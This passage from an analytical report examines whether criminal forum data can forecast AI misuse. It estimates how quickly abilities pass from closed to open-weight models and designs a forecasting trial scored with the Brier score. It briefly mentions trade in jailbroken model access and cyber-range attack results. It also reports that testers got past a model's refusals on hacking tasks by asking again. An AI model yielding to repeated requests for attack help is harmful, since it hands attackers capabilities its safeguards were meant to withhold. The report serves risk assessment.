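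The formula itself handles rare catastrophes poorly. It works well when many people make many attempts, because averages are meaningful in those cases. A biological attack might involve one group, one attempt and enormous damage. If nobody has ever carried out a particular kind of attack, the starting number of actors is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues illustrate this problem with unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. They also warn that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate, although such losses may account for much of the expected harm.

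Past experience cannot settle forecasts of catastrophic attacks. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without an attack is 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is right. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, though the two estimates differ tenfold. Ten years of silence on forums would probably be even weaker evidence.

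### Four kinds of misuse

Forum data is likely to help forecast fraud. Fraudsters are numerous, make many attempts and buy services from one another, so the forums can provide evidence on adoption, cost and bottlenecks. Banks and police also record losses, which forecasters can use to check their predictions. The main gap in the forum data is professional gangs organised like offices, and AI companies' own records cover some of those.

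The case for using these signals is strongest for abuse imagery. An image on a forum shows that someone has adopted the tool and used it successfully, so an observer sees several terms of the formula at once. The IWF's early warning about video was clearly right, although its counts from one forum poorly predicted how fast reports would grow. The relevant models are open-weight image and video generators, so testing the leading chatbots would add little.

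Forecasts of hacking should give forums modest weight. Forums can show which cheap models ordinary criminals prefer and whether access is becoming easier. Tests, releases of free attack software and internet scans are probably better guides to when attacks will rise, as ARTEX showed. Forecasts of state hacking should give forums almost no weight.

Forums add almost nothing to forecasts of AI misuse for biological weapons. They have no regular trade in such weapons to measure, and a credible request for help is a matter for the police rather than evidence of a trend. Capability tests, uplift studies and platform records are much more relevant, because someone who needs a model's help can ask for it without telling anyone else. If that person runs an open-weight model on a private computer, there would be no platform records.

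### How long before criminals catch up?

The value of any warning depends on how quickly a new ability reaches criminals. The ability often appears first in a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. An open-weight model then gains the same ability, criminals teach others to use it or sell access to it, and recorded harm follows.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the first part of this route for hacking. It compares the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on narrow tasks, a gap of four months. On the cyber ranges, it matched a model from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months.

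The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

AISI cautioned that the comparison might not hold for the large jump in ability with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides partial evidence. TechInformed reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and that Moonshot later released its weights. Moonshot had planned that release for the end of July, so it came about four months after Mythos Preview if the company kept to the plan. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but not that it can do so reliably.

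The table sets this beside three earlier cases. "Not needed" means that criminals used the closed product directly.

| Ability | Closed model or product | Comparable open-weight model | Criminal guide or sale | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images | DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | First abuse-image guide, March 2023 | 2,978 criminal images on one forum, September 2023 |
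| Chatbots | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Not needed | WormGPT, June 2023 | None traced to WormGPT |
| Programming agents | Claude Code, February 2025 | Not needed | Not needed | Data theft and extortion, June 2025 |
| Attacks on whole networks | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, about July 2026 | No dated case | No dated case at this level |

For images, the full route took about 17 months: four until an open-weight model, seven more until the first guide, and another six until the first large count of criminal images. The harm began before anyone counted it, so the true delay was shorter. The delay from Claude Code's first release to a known extortion campaign was only about four months, because the criminal did not have to wait for an open-weight copy. Attackers abused the ARTEX software about a month after its release, but the models they connected to it were often well behind the best.

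A reasonable estimate is therefore four to seven months from a closed model to a comparable open-weight one, and then a few weeks to a year until recorded crime. The first delay has probably been shrinking. The cases for the second are too few and too different to show a trend, and they exclude abilities criminals have never taken up.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail the most capable models by as much as they have recently, one with similar hacking ability would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Anyone who waited for criminals to discuss that open-weight model on forums would lose most of the time available to prepare. Discussion after its release could still help forecast how widely criminals would use it.

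### A fair test

Researchers could test experimentally whether forum data improves forecasts. They would first write down the indicators, the search terms and the level that counts as a warning. One indicator might be the number of separate sellers of jailbroken access who complete at least five escrow sales a month, with a warning if that number doubles and stays there for three months. Counting posts would be easier than counting sellers, but one busy seller could double the number of posts.

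Next, they would write questions with a date and an outside source for the answer. These could include:

- Will the NCSC rate more than 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to 31 August 2027? (It rated 80 in the previous year.)
- Will the FBI publish a notice by 30 June 2027 about an attack framework that its 2026 notices did not name?
- Will the IWF count more criminal AI videos in 2027 than in 2026?
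- Will AISI report by 30 June 2027 that an open-weight model has solved Zero Energy?

Forum data should not help with the AISI question. If forecasters who have the data do much better on that question, they are probably just more skilled or luckier.

The researchers would randomly assign forecasters to two groups. Both would receive the same news, test results and company reports, but only one would also receive the forum data. The study would need fewer people if everyone received the forum data halfway through and the researchers compared their answers before and after, but forecasters may improve their answers just by reconsidering a question. The firm that supplies the data should not help judge the outcomes.

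The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of the answers. For each question, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = sum of (forecast − outcome)² ÷ number of questions

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table works through five questions with invented answers.

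| Question | Outcome | Forecast without forum data | Squared error | Forecast with forum data | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| D | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| E | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.150 | | 0.078 |

Here the forum data cuts the error by 48%, even though it makes the forecast for question C worse. A forecaster who knew only that two of the five events would happen, and so answered 40% to every question, would score 0.24.

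Five questions are far too few to rule out luck. Suppose the real improvement is 0.02 per question and the difference between the groups varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 441 questions ((2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)²). The questions would also need to be fairly independent, because twenty about one wave of attacks provide much less information than twenty about different crimes.

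The researchers should also report fraud, abuse imagery and hacking separately, since a good result for one could hide a bad result for another. The test would not work for biological attacks, because a forecaster who answered 0% every year would have a perfect score until an attack happened.

### When criminals know the indicator

An indicator that works in a private trial may stop working once criminals know about it. Sellers would want it to rise because reports of growing demand advertise their products, and security firms would also benefit from a rise. Criminals who use a method themselves would want the indicator to stay low so that AI companies and potential victims don't react. Others might flood a forum with talk of one kind of attack while preparing another.

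The best protection against false signals is an indicator that is expensive to fake. In a hypothetical case, a seller could post 200 false advertisements for almost nothing, but faking 200 sales of $100 each through an escrow service that charges 5% would cost $1,000 in fees and require believable buyers. Researchers can make faking harder still by counting only established buyers, limiting how much any one forum can affect the total, and requiring a matching change in a separate source such as internet scans or platform records.

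Researchers could also keep the exact indicators secret during the trial. To prove later that they had not changed them, they could start by publishing a hash of the document that lists them. Changing even one word of the document would change the hash. Outsiders could check the indicators after the trial ended, but not while decisions were being made.

None of these measures would stop criminals from hiding. Moving a conversation to a private channel costs almost nothing, whereas faking demand costs money. A company therefore should not weaken its safeguards just because an indicator falls, although a rise in a well-designed indicator can justify a closer look. Weakening safeguards by mistake is riskiest with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
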